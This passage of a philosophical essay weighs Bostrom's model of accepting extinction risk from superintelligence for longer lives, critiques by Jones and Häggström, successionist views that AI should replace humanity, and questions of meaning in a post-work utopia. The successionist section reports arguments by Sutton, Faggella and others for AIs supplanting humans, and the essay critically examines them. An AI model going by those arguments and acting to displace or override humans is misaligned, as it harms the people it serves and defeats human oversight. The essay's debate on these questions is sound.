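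In general, people should launch once the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where r = −ln(1 − g) and g is the fraction of the remaining risk that research removes each year. Bostrom finds the longest delays at intermediate rates of progress. At 1 percent a year, the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately despite the 50 percent risk. If the risk halved every year, people would wait only 3.9 years and launch at about 3 percent.

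He then adds three considerations, each of which changes the best date:

- Discounting means caring less about benefits the further away they are. It makes the distant centuries worth less compared with the next few decades, so people should protect those decades and wait longer.
- If life after AI is better as well as longer, waiting also postpones the improvement. This favours an earlier launch.
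- Risk aversion means that additional years matter less to people who already expect many. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, even if someone added a year to the prize. This favours waiting.

The table shows how these change the example, with each row keeping the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
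| All years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Discounting of 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Typical risk aversion | About 9 years | About 31% |

The adjustments move the recommended launch date by several years, but the launch would still have a 20% to 40% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's preferred policy depends on when safety research works best. He expects rapid progress once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence to study and test, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests with uncertain results, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This advice is sensible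 if the people in charge would stop after a failed test, a condition Bostrom recognises as crucial.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. The model assumes that each person's yearly risk of death is constant. In the example with a 50 percent risk and 5 percent yearly progress, someone who expects nine more years of life should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects sixty more should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom argues that prioritising people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

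If medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, people could wait longer to build it. Bostrom imagines that people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. They might then reasonably postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. In his simple model, if ordinary medicine let people live as long without superintelligence as with it, and AI didn't improve their quality of life, no risk would be worth taking. The argument for accepting a large risk therefore assumes that only superintelligence can deliver the cure in time.

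### Jones on growth and longer lives

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2023), reaches more cautious results with a similar method. It first considers an AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent without making people live longer, but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

The acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of additional consumption falls as people get richer. Economists represent this with γ (gamma), and a higher γ means a faster fall. With γ close to 1, Jones's society should accept a risk of up to 35 percent. The limit is 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when γ is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent when γ is 2, because well-being then has a maximum.

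Longer lives make a much greater difference. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". More consumption adds little to the life of someone already rich, but extra years of life can be compared directly with the years that a disaster would take away.

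The two models' results differ mostly because they assume different lifespans and discount rates. Bostrom's simple formula, with Jones's lifespans, gives a threshold of 1 − 100/200, or 50 percent. Adding Jones's effective discount rate of 1 percent a year lowers the threshold to 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25 percent. The rest of Jones's 29 percent comes from faster growth. Bostrom gets 97 percent because he assumes lives of 1,400 years and begins without discounting.

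Jones also includes people who don't yet exist. In his model, concern for future generations makes people more cautious about extinction as long as AI doesn't extend lives. But if AI also halves mortality, putting much more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all those future people would live longer too.

This depends on letting the population grow. In Jones's simplest example, the number of births each year stays the same, so doubling lifespans eventually doubles the number of people alive. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that. But if the population can't grow, doubling lifespans halves the number of births, and the total number of years people live stays the same. The same utilitarian would then accept no risk of extinction for longer lives alone. People alive now would still gain,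 but at the expense of others who would otherwise have been born.

### Ninety-seven dead for every three saved

Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each gives an individual a 10 percent chance of dying. He adds that many people instinctively see the two as different, which could justify more caution.

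Bostrom also treats the probability of doom as the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill, in a footnote. A critic responded by imagining that someone could give 3 percent of humanity 1,400 more years each by killing the other 97 percent. The simple model rates this deal as highly as a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would call the deal monstrous, but the gamble seems worse because the deal leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

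Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that average life expectancy would rise if the risk were below about 97 percent. It was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and it ignores risk aversion and the distribution of benefits. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He also pointed out that a survival lottery would give people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

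These are fair answers to the 97 percent figure, but as the critic pointed out, they are less reassuring about the later models. In the example without discounting, the best launch date carries a 32 percent risk, which in the model is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live for centuries. Bostrom can still say that risking a death is different from deliberately causing one. But if that difference matters, life expectancy alone can't determine whether people should launch.

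### Who agreed to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's whole argument reckless and criticizes him for saying nothing about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery on her own heart, but launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone in the hospital at once, including visitors and patients with minor injuries.

Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doesn't ask for unanimity, since that would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive. A majority vote would be far better than leaving the decision to a few companies, but it still wouldn't be consent in the medical sense. If 60 percent of the patients in a hospital vote for a dangerous operation, the other 40 percent have not agreed to have it.

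A vote against launching would also impose its outcome on those who lost. A man of 80 who wanted to take the gamble would probably die without the cure. His position differs from that of someone killed by a failed launch, because nobody caused his old age. But he could reasonably complain that younger people, who have time to wait, had decided for him.

When another critic said that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that patients need to know the risks and benefits before they decide, and that one can analyse these without settling who should decide. He also expects the processes that determine the outcome to be less than fully legitimate, whatever philosophers recommend. His first point is right, and it makes his paper potentially useful to voters, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the analysis without asking them.

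### What people want besides years

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. If an average person were asked how large a risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects she would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. An advocate could reply that she is confused about her own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and says he would not favour it when it means accepting a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

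He is guessing about her answer, and people often reject strange offers before thinking about them. But he is right that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Other critics mention wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands.

Bostrom thinks people's wishes to protect their families roughly cancel out in deciding when to launch superintelligence. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they might prefer an earlier one for her sake. His conclusion seems hasty, because many grandparents would give up their own last chance at a longer life to protect a child, and many would be horrified if the child took a serious risk of dying young for them.

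Bostrom replied to a critic that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already use technology they don't understand. Both points are true, but a person who can't explain how her refrigerator works can still decide what to put in it. People who refuse to hand decisions to an AI are usually worried about losing that kind of control.

The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. Some critics think that a failed launch could leave people alive under a cruel ruler or a cruel machine, with no escape. Suppose failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good. Launching would then be better than refusing only if (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 were more than 40, which lowers the highest acceptable chance of failure from 97 percent to about 49. Medical progress would make this danger worse, because the technology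 that lets people live for centuries could also keep prisoners alive that long.

### The people who would come later

Counting only people alive now makes the greatest difference. If any earlier generation had reasoned this way, it would have accepted a 97 percent chance of human extinction in exchange for a slightly better than 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Humanity would probably have gone extinct, and nobody alive today would exist.

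Häggström finds this restriction especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the far future a serious subject in ethics. As Bostrom notes, he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile, from an impersonal point of view, if they made extinction less likely. Häggström calls the passage that limits the new paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He expects Bostrom to tell critics that the paper only works out what one moral view implies, but he thinks philosophers are also responsible for which calculations they publish first.

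Bostrom has given much the same answer to other critics. He says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth knowing. He also states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the subtitle, "Considerations for Existing People", does indicate the paper's scope. But in the abstract he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification, and a hurried reader could easily take this as his overall judgement.

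He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government can care much more about its present citizens and still care whether anyone comes after them.

Even a limited concern for later generations would justify a considerably longer wait. In the example with a 50 percent initial risk, suppose people would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy to make extinction less likely. By Bostrom's formulas, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 percent to about 16 percent. Their life expectancy would still be almost 700 years.

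Anyone who counts future lives must also decide which lives to count. When Bostrom describes the benefits of superintelligence, he mentions the long-term flourishing of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include machines.

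## Whether humanity should be the measure

If intelligent machines are among the future lives worth caring about, why must the future include humans? Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. They see nothing special in human limits, so arguments for preserving mortality and error don't persuade them. They also have little interest in curing ageing, because that would keep humans in charge.

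Few successionists hate people. They want humans to leave successors, and Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes them from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want humans to disappear and leave nothing like themselves behind.

### From *Mind Children* to the Worthy Successor

The best-known image of this view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for people for a time and then, like grown children, to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away." The economist Robin Hanson uses the same image in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he argues that people must free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what to become.

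Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025, also compares AIs to children. He asked a *Wall Street Journal* essayist whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. In extracts reprinted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the essayist asks Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answers, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He says that most species go extinct eventually, and that human extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

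Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a following for the idea that humanity should have a "worthy successor." He interviews guests about posthuman intelligences "that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity," as one episode's page, The Trajectory's *Brian Thomas Swimme*, puts it. He organised a symposium in New York in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was in probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

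Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, he thinks people should let it. Over drinks afterwards, one of his guests, a biologist, said he wanted people to merge with AI and let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. Another guest, a researcher from a major AI company, didn't mind if no humans survived. He said AIs had learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

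It is hard to say how many people agree with them. Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy attended, and she considers the view highly influential. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who hears such talk at researchers' dinners and parties, thinks few people believe it but that those who do hold influential positions. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, since Carson attended too. Jokes online are also weak evidence. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once told the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, "you cannot outaccelerate me." But Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Altman writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them."

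### Why greater minds might have the better claim

The successionists' argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A being matters because of what it can experience and achieve, whatever its body consists of.
2. AIs could one day experience and achieve far more than humans.
3. Such AIs would matter at least as much as humans, and perhaps more.
4. The future should belong to the beings who would make the most of it.
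5. Humans should therefore give way to such AIs, even if humanity dies out.

If this is right, a life is no better for being short or full of mistakes. Even if only a creature that knows grief can write a great requiem, a machine might grieve more deeply than any human and write a better one.

The first premise is attractive. It would be wrong to torture a visitor from another planet, even though she has no human DNA. The second premise is riskier, because intelligence and consciousness may not go together. An AI could design starships and feel nothing, and giving it the future would put out Faggella's flame. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, but the title of his interview with The Trajectory makes consciousness a condition: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine,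 and a handover that ended in extinction would be irreversible.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A pianist might make far better use of a house than its owner does, but that gives her no right to it. Only someone who wants as much value as possible, no matter who has it, would think otherwise.

Even someone who would welcome AI as humanity's heir has little reason to want humans gone. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so machines could leave the whole planet to people and still collect nearly all of it. Sutton's condition, that humans are holding the universe back, would therefore be very hard to meet. A strict maximiser could object that even this share would support many machine minds, but by the same reasoning she should give up her own flat to any AI that could put a server in it. An AI that would not spare its makers one part in two billion also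 hardly seems a worthy heir.

Sutton also argues, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that some kind of succession is inevitable, whether or not it would be good. He reasons that no organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He counts humans augmented by AI among the possible successors. If he is right, people still don't have to welcome succession, just as they don't have to welcome old age. His first premise could also become false, because governments sometimes agree to restrict a technology.

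Sutton encourages people to welcome succession by AI. He said they can choose to regard AIs as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would hand power to a generation of future Nazis just because they were family. Patel would rather give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but he did say that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people." This is a large concession, because most people would presumably refuse to let AI replace them, and a voluntary succession would have to leave them alone.

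The comparison with children is also misleading about freedom. Parents can leave a daughter free by not interfering, because she has a character of her own. But a company that trains an AI gives it a character whether it means to or not, so it can't start by leaving the AI alone.

Each side has a theory about why the other is mistaken. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people find the risks of AI painful to think about, and that calling humanity's replacement heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. Lanier has heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes a person too committed to the human species. Both theories could be true of some people, but neither shows that the belief it explains is false.

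### The point of view of the universe

Sutton asks people to set aside their human perspective and take "the point of view of the universe". From that perspective, he says, designed minds are the fourth great stage of history, after stars, planets and life.

In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006, after his death, Bernard Williams considers the old worry that humans are unimportant in the cosmos. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it, and people learn nothing about themselves by discovering that they are unimportant to it. In his view, people value things from a human point of view because they are human, and those values don't depend on a cosmic one. Samuel similarly says that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us."

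A successionist can argue, without appealing to the universe's point of view, that bliss would be good for the machines that felt it, just as human happiness is good for humans. Williams does not dispute this, but it is a more modest claim. Because the machines don't exist yet, humans aren't selfishly keeping a future from anyone.

### Which side are you on?

Williams then imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth and know human history well. They conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Suppose some people follow the aliens' reasoning and decide to help them. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these people is "Which side are you on?"

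He thinks loyalty to one's species can be a reason in itself, as loyalty to a culture or a nation can, and he doesn't claim that the aliens have miscalculated. A man who helps his sister move house because she is his sister hasn't reasoned badly, even if a stranger down the road needs help more. The man would be mistaken only if he thought everyone else should also put his sister first.

Taking humanity's side against the aliens seems to be more than self-interest, even though the aliens are going to kill the people who resist them. Suppose they offer one woman a long and comfortable life on another planet if she tells them how to disable the Earth's defences. She would lose nothing by accepting, but most people would still call her a traitor. An old man with no family and a month to live could also take humanity's side, although he has almost nothing to gain.

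But loyalty has limits. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, and aliens who wanted to stop this would have a good case. A loyal human could accept that they were right about the animals and still resist human extinction. Williams makes the problem harder by supposing that humans can't improve. A mother can love a son who will certainly kill again, but she shouldn't hide him from the police. Williams shows that loyalty is a reason to side with humanity, but leaves open how much harm to others it can outweigh.

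### The comparison with racism

Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist", an accusation that the philosopher Peter Singer had made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that humans who give less weight to the equal interests of animals make the same mistake as racists, who give less weight to the interests of people of another race. Anyone who prefers humans to conscious machines might seem to be making this mistake too.

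Williams replied that racists have rarely offered race alone as their reason. Instead, they falsely claimed that other people were stupid or dangerous. But people openly say "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, and that reason doesn't depend on a false belief. This reply is only partly convincing, because some racists have openly appealed to loyalty to their own blood, and they would have been wrong even if they had made no factual errors. Singer answered Williams in 2009 that people also ask which side someone is on during wars and ethnic conflicts, where the question makes doubt look like treason.

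A better defence is that loyalty can justify helping one's own first, but not harming others for their sake. A woman may rescue her brother from a fire before a stranger, but she may not push the stranger into the fire to save him. Slave owners did something like pushing the stranger, and they did it to people who already existed. Humans who decline to build a successor do nothing to anyone, because the successor never exists. If declining wronged the machines that might have existed, a couple who stopped at two children would wrong the third child they might have had.

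This defence works only until conscious machines exist. Enslaving them, or deleting them when a newer model came out, would then harm someone, and "they aren't human" would be as poor an excuse as it would be for torturing the visitor from another planet.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

Loyalty to humanity explains little about what is good in humanity. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different reason for preferring what already exists. In "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011 after his death, he argues that valuing a thing differs from valuing the amount of value in it. Someone who would destroy a fine painting to make room for a slightly finer one values the painting's fineness rather than the painting itself.

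Cohen distinguishes between valuing something as the particular thing it is, as an art lover values a painting, and valuing it because of its connection with one's own life. His example of the second was an eraser he had used since he became a lecturer. He would have hated to lose it, even if someone had given him an identical one. People can value humanity in both ways.

Cohen's conservatism is a bias towards existing value, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose something that exists is worth 10 on some scale. A maximiser would exchange it for anything worth 11. Cohen's conservative would refuse 11 but may accept 50, and successionists promise a successor worth millions. If humanity were valuable only in the way a painting is, a valuable enough successor would justify replacing it.

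People don't treat one another like paintings, though. No parents would exchange their son for a cleverer boy, even one a million times cleverer. If humanity deserves even some of the attachment parents feel to their child, the size of the promised gain matters much less. Cohen's view gives people a reason not to sacrifice humanity to create new minds, but no reason to prevent new minds from existing alongside humans.

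Bigots can misuse this kind of argument. A man who wants to keep foreign families out of his street can say he values the street as it is. Cohen blocks this by refusing to extend his conservatism to justice, so the age of an unfair arrangement is no reason to keep it. Anyone who uses his argument to defend a human future must therefore show that keeping it wrongs nobody. To be consistent, they must also accept that conscious machines, once they existed, would be particular things of value too, and that there would be reason to protect those machines from people who wanted to replace them.

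### The asteroid after your death

Samuel Scheffler gives a third defence in the same book in which he argues that people need death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. The asteroid would not shorten their lives, but Scheffler expects that many of the things they now do would seem much less worth doing.

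This is Scheffler's afterlife conjecture, in which "afterlife" means only that other people go on living after one's own death. It is most plausible for work with distant results. A researcher who hopes to contribute to a cure for cancer in fifty years would have no patients to help if humanity died out before then. Scheffler thinks people might also lose interest in having children, writing history or composing music, and perhaps even enjoy ordinary pleasures less.

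Scheffler adds a second case to answer the objection that people would simply be grieving for everyone who was about to die young. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people have become infertile, so nobody dies early but humanity slowly comes to an end. James's characters sink into apathy, which Scheffler finds believable. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival, because everyone already knows that they will die and most people still find plenty worth doing.

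This is an untested prediction about psychology. In comments published with Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that people would still have reason to enjoy friendship and music, which don't depend on posterity. Susan Wolf, another commentator, suggested that people might respond to the news by taking care of one another. The human species will die out eventually anyway, and few people give up their work over that. Scheffler seems right that people would see less point in cancer research, but it is much less clear that they would lose interest in dinner with friends.

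The conjecture is a fairly good reply to the charge of self-interest. The researcher wants future patients to be well, and her work makes sense because of them. Since she will be dead, she isn't hoping that they will do something for her.

The argument from loss of meaning is weaker against the comparison with racism. A white supremacist might sincerely report that his life would lose its meaning if there were no white people after him, but that wouldn't oblige anyone to arrange the future to suit him. The last speakers of a dying language might say something similar about their language, and most people would sympathise, because the speakers want something they love to continue without needing anyone else to have less. The loss of meaning is therefore evidence of how much people care about humanity's future, but it can't prove that they are right to care.

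The conjecture also does not settle whether those who come afterwards must be human. If an asteroid were going to kill every human but leave behind machines that cared about number theory, a mathematician might be consoled. For the AI researcher at Faggella's symposium, it was enough that machines had learned from human texts. A novelist would probably want readers who know what it is like to be jealous or to bury a father, and using her book as training data is not the same as reading it. A parent wants a future for her own child, whom no machine could replace.

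### Ageless humans

Much of this defends human survival, which doesn't require human limits. If Williams's aliens left behind a cure for ageing and went home, a loyal human could take it. Loyalty would be a better reason to refuse if the aliens stayed to run the planet, because people who wanted humanity to have its own future might want humans to decide what that future was.

Scheffler's conjecture is compatible with agelessness too. If the people in James's novel had stopped ageing when they became infertile, they might have missed having children around, but there would still have been people in five hundred years to read the histories and hear the music.

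Cohen's argument could support limits if mortal life, with its grandparents and inheritances, is itself something valuable that people should keep. Institutions often last by replacing their members, and an Oxford college would be a different place if its fellows never left. Cohen also thought people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their wishes, which is close to Sandel's view of children. But Cohen's conservative has an even clearer reason to resist death. When a woman of ninety dies and a baby is born, the world loses a particular person whom others value and gains someone else. Cohen's attitude gives people a reason not to accept that exchange merely because the baby has more to look forward to. It counts against the argument that the old should make room for the young, unless the custom of making room is worth more than the people lost to it.

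At some point a changed human might no longer be human. Samuel points out that *Homo sapiens* has always changed, and that even the diet that came with farming reshaped human jaws. She thinks humanists who locate value in fixed human traits, as she takes Leo to do in his encyclical, have no good way to decide which changes to accept. A cure for ageing is an easy case, because a woman of three hundred would still have the same friends and sense of humour. It is harder to say whether a mind would still be human after running on a computer for a million years and editing itself every week. It is unclear whether Williams's loyalty would extend to such a mind, and it may be unreasonable to expect a clear answer.

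Even if people stayed recognisably human, their survival might not preserve everything Scheffler wanted. The cancer researcher in his example needs there to be future patients, but she also needs a disease that she can help to cure. A godlike AI could leave humanity alive and well but cure cancer before she could contribute.

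## What people would have left to do

A cancer researcher's patients would be right not to mind if an AI found the cure before she did. But if AI also did the work of doctors, builders, teachers and novelists, people might live for centuries without anyone needing them to do anything.

### Nozick's machines

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out to choose more experiences from a large library. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

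Nozick's experience machine provides a weak objection to godlike AI, because a patient the AI cured would really be well. His result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce", is a closer comparison. If a researcher would have found a cure after twenty years, the machine produces that cure, and her patients are as well off as if she had found it herself.

Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us", and suggested that people may want to live actively, in contact with reality. He didn't work out exactly what would be wrong with using them.

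A researcher's wish to find a cure herself is a poor reason to refuse one from a godlike AI. If she would rather have her patients wait twenty years so that she could save them, she cares too little about them. The AI is more troubling when the result matters mainly to the person who wanted to produce it. Suppose a woman has always meant to write a novel about her grandmother. The AI could give her the book tonight, word for word as she would have written it, but she would miss the three years of writing in which she would have found out what she thought of her grandmother.

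A godlike AI could be even more discouraging than the result machine. The machine's output depends on its owner, so a poor novelist gets a poor novel. The AI could write a better book than she ever would, and she might wonder why anyone should read hers.

### Achievement when help is always available

The woman would miss out on achievement, which the philosopher Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. For Bradford, difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for someone with one arm. Competence requires people to understand what they are doing, but luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin. The product needn't be valuable; being on top of Everest, for example, is worth nothing in itself.

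Bradford thinks achievements are good because they exercise characteristically human capacities. Difficult work exercises the will, and competent work exercises reason. If so, an AI that can do everything threatens the difficulty and the competence of achievements to different degrees.

Much of what people do would still be difficult even if AI could do it easily. Flying to the summit of Everest is no achievement, but helicopters don't make the climb any easier. Dunkle, in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, measures difficulty by what other people would need to do to compete, rather than by how hard someone worked. If AIs counted as competitors, nothing people did would be difficult by this measure. But nobody thinks less of sprinters because cars can outrun them.

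Competence is at greater risk. A chess player who takes an AI's advice on every move may win, but she has contributed little of the skill. If she asks for a hint only when she is stuck, she deserves more of the credit, though she may never learn what she could have done with another hour's thought. People have rarely had to decide how much help to refuse, because help has usually been expensive or unavailable.

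The product would still have value, but people would no longer be adding that value to the world. Bradford accepts that an achievement is worth more when its product is valuable. *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, by Danaher and Nyholm (2020), argues that AI is already creating achievement gaps at work, where achievement is a large part of what makes the work meaningful. A radiologist who signs off on an AI's correct diagnoses still helps patients get treatment, but she has less to be proud of.

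Bradford considers an awkward consequence of valuing difficulty. Washing clothes with a washboard is hard, so it seems to be an achievement, but nobody with a washing machine has much reason to do it. She replies in part that people have more valuable achievements to pursue and more pressing obligations. This reply is weaker if an AI has met all the obligations and made all the useful products. Writing a novel would still take more thought than doing laundry, but it would have lost some of its other advantages. Bradford also points out that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. They do this in their free time, which suggests that they value some difficult activities for their own sake.

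### Suits and the Grasshopper

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people with no work left to do would play games, and that this would be the ideal life. The book's hero comes from Aesop's fable about a grasshopper who sings all summer while the ants store food. Research Outreach (2020) describes the book as a conflict between the ants' ideology of work and the Grasshopper's ideology of play.

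Suits needed a definition of a game, and Idrottsforum, a sports studies site, reprints his full version. Golf illustrates its parts:

- The player tries to bring about something she could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin word for play.
- She uses only the means that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole.
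- She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible, which Suits calls the lusory attitude.

Bernard Suits briefly defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he notes that adding such obstacles would be irrational outside games. According to a stricter account in a New Statesman essay (2019), players must accept the rules because they want the challenge, so a real mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride.

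In Suits's utopia, machines supply every need on request and scientists have discovered everything. John Striver, who lives there, still wants to build houses. Because he could get any house by asking, the obstacles he overcomes in building one are unnecessary, which makes his carpentry a game. A scientist who works out an answer instead of looking it up is also playing a game.

Near the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper has a vision of how this could go wrong. People like Striver decide that their lives are not worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that problems solved long ago need solving again.

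These people think a game matters only if it serves something outside itself. They are partly right. People in a city care about a cup final partly because their families have followed the team for generations, and the players care partly because their careers depend on it. Thomas Hurka, whose analysis Danaher uses in an essay for the IEET, answers that a game's goal can be trivial because the value lies in the difficult pursuit. That explains how two strangers can become absorbed in a game of chess with nothing at stake, but not why someone should be content with nothing but games, especially someone whose job, such as nursing, used to help others.

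Suits's utopia is also narrower than it has to be, because people could have plenty to do without working or playing games. Two friends talking over dinner are not overcoming unnecessary obstacles, and neither is a man listening to Schubert.

### Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) examines a world like Suits's in much more detail. He assumes people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what they would live for in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort.

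Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Shallow redundancy means machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could deal with this by teaching people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy means leisure activities lose their practical point too. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives as examples tiny robots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep and an AI that edits new knowledge directly into their brains. The writer Chace adds that parenting could lose its point, because robots might be better parents.

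In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton. People have to earn rent and brush their teeth, and these demands give their lives a shape. He asks whether people without such demands would become contented "pleasure blobs". His answer, which The Independent calls "five rings of defence", is a list of goods that could survive:

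- Pleasure. Bostrom thinks critics dismiss it too quickly and that it might be the most important good of all.
- Experience with more in it than pleasure, such as the appreciation of beauty or a deep truth. AI might enlarge people's minds so that they could appreciate more.
- Activity that is worth doing for its own sake.
- Artificial purpose, which people create by setting themselves a goal and ruling out the shortcuts, as golfers do.
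- Purposes that come from other people and from shared traditions.

The tank in Nozick's thought experiment could supply pleasure and beautiful experiences, so anyone who would refuse to enter it wants more than those. Artificial purpose adds real activity, such as playing golf, but Bostrom admits that some people will find it fake because nobody needs the ball to go into the hole.

He therefore looks for purposes that people don't just make up for themselves. Suppose Anna wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Anna to do something herself. No AI can do it for her, because then Anna wouldn't have done it. His interviewer gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple could still be disappointed that their friend hadn't bothered to write it. Traditions can work the same way, because a family that had robots perform its rituals would not have kept the tradition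 going.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of this gimmicky. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber someone to rescue from sadness. The complaint is fair when people adopt a wish only to keep a friend busy. But a girl who wants her father at her school concert did not adopt that wish to keep him busy, and a better listener could not take his place.

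Such purposes last only as long as people keep wanting things from one another, and people may stop, as the father did when his AI kept him company. Bostrom himself thinks AI companions may become more charming than most people, and he wonders whether the disgust many feel at this is wisdom or only prejudice. An aligned AI couldn't keep people wanting things from one another without interfering with their desires.

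Bostrom also thinks there are "quiet values" that people now overlook because they have more urgent concerns. People who no longer had to fight disease and injustice might care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is plausible, since people with free time often take up such things. It is hard to know how far quiet values could sustain people, because nobody has ever lived on them alone.

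Even if all five defences hold, people might still have less meaningful lives. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value in the world. People whose efforts are entirely redundant could not do that. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in his utopia could do better than anyone now. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never systematically defends this view of meaning against its rivals or says how much pleasure and beauty would make up for lost meaning.

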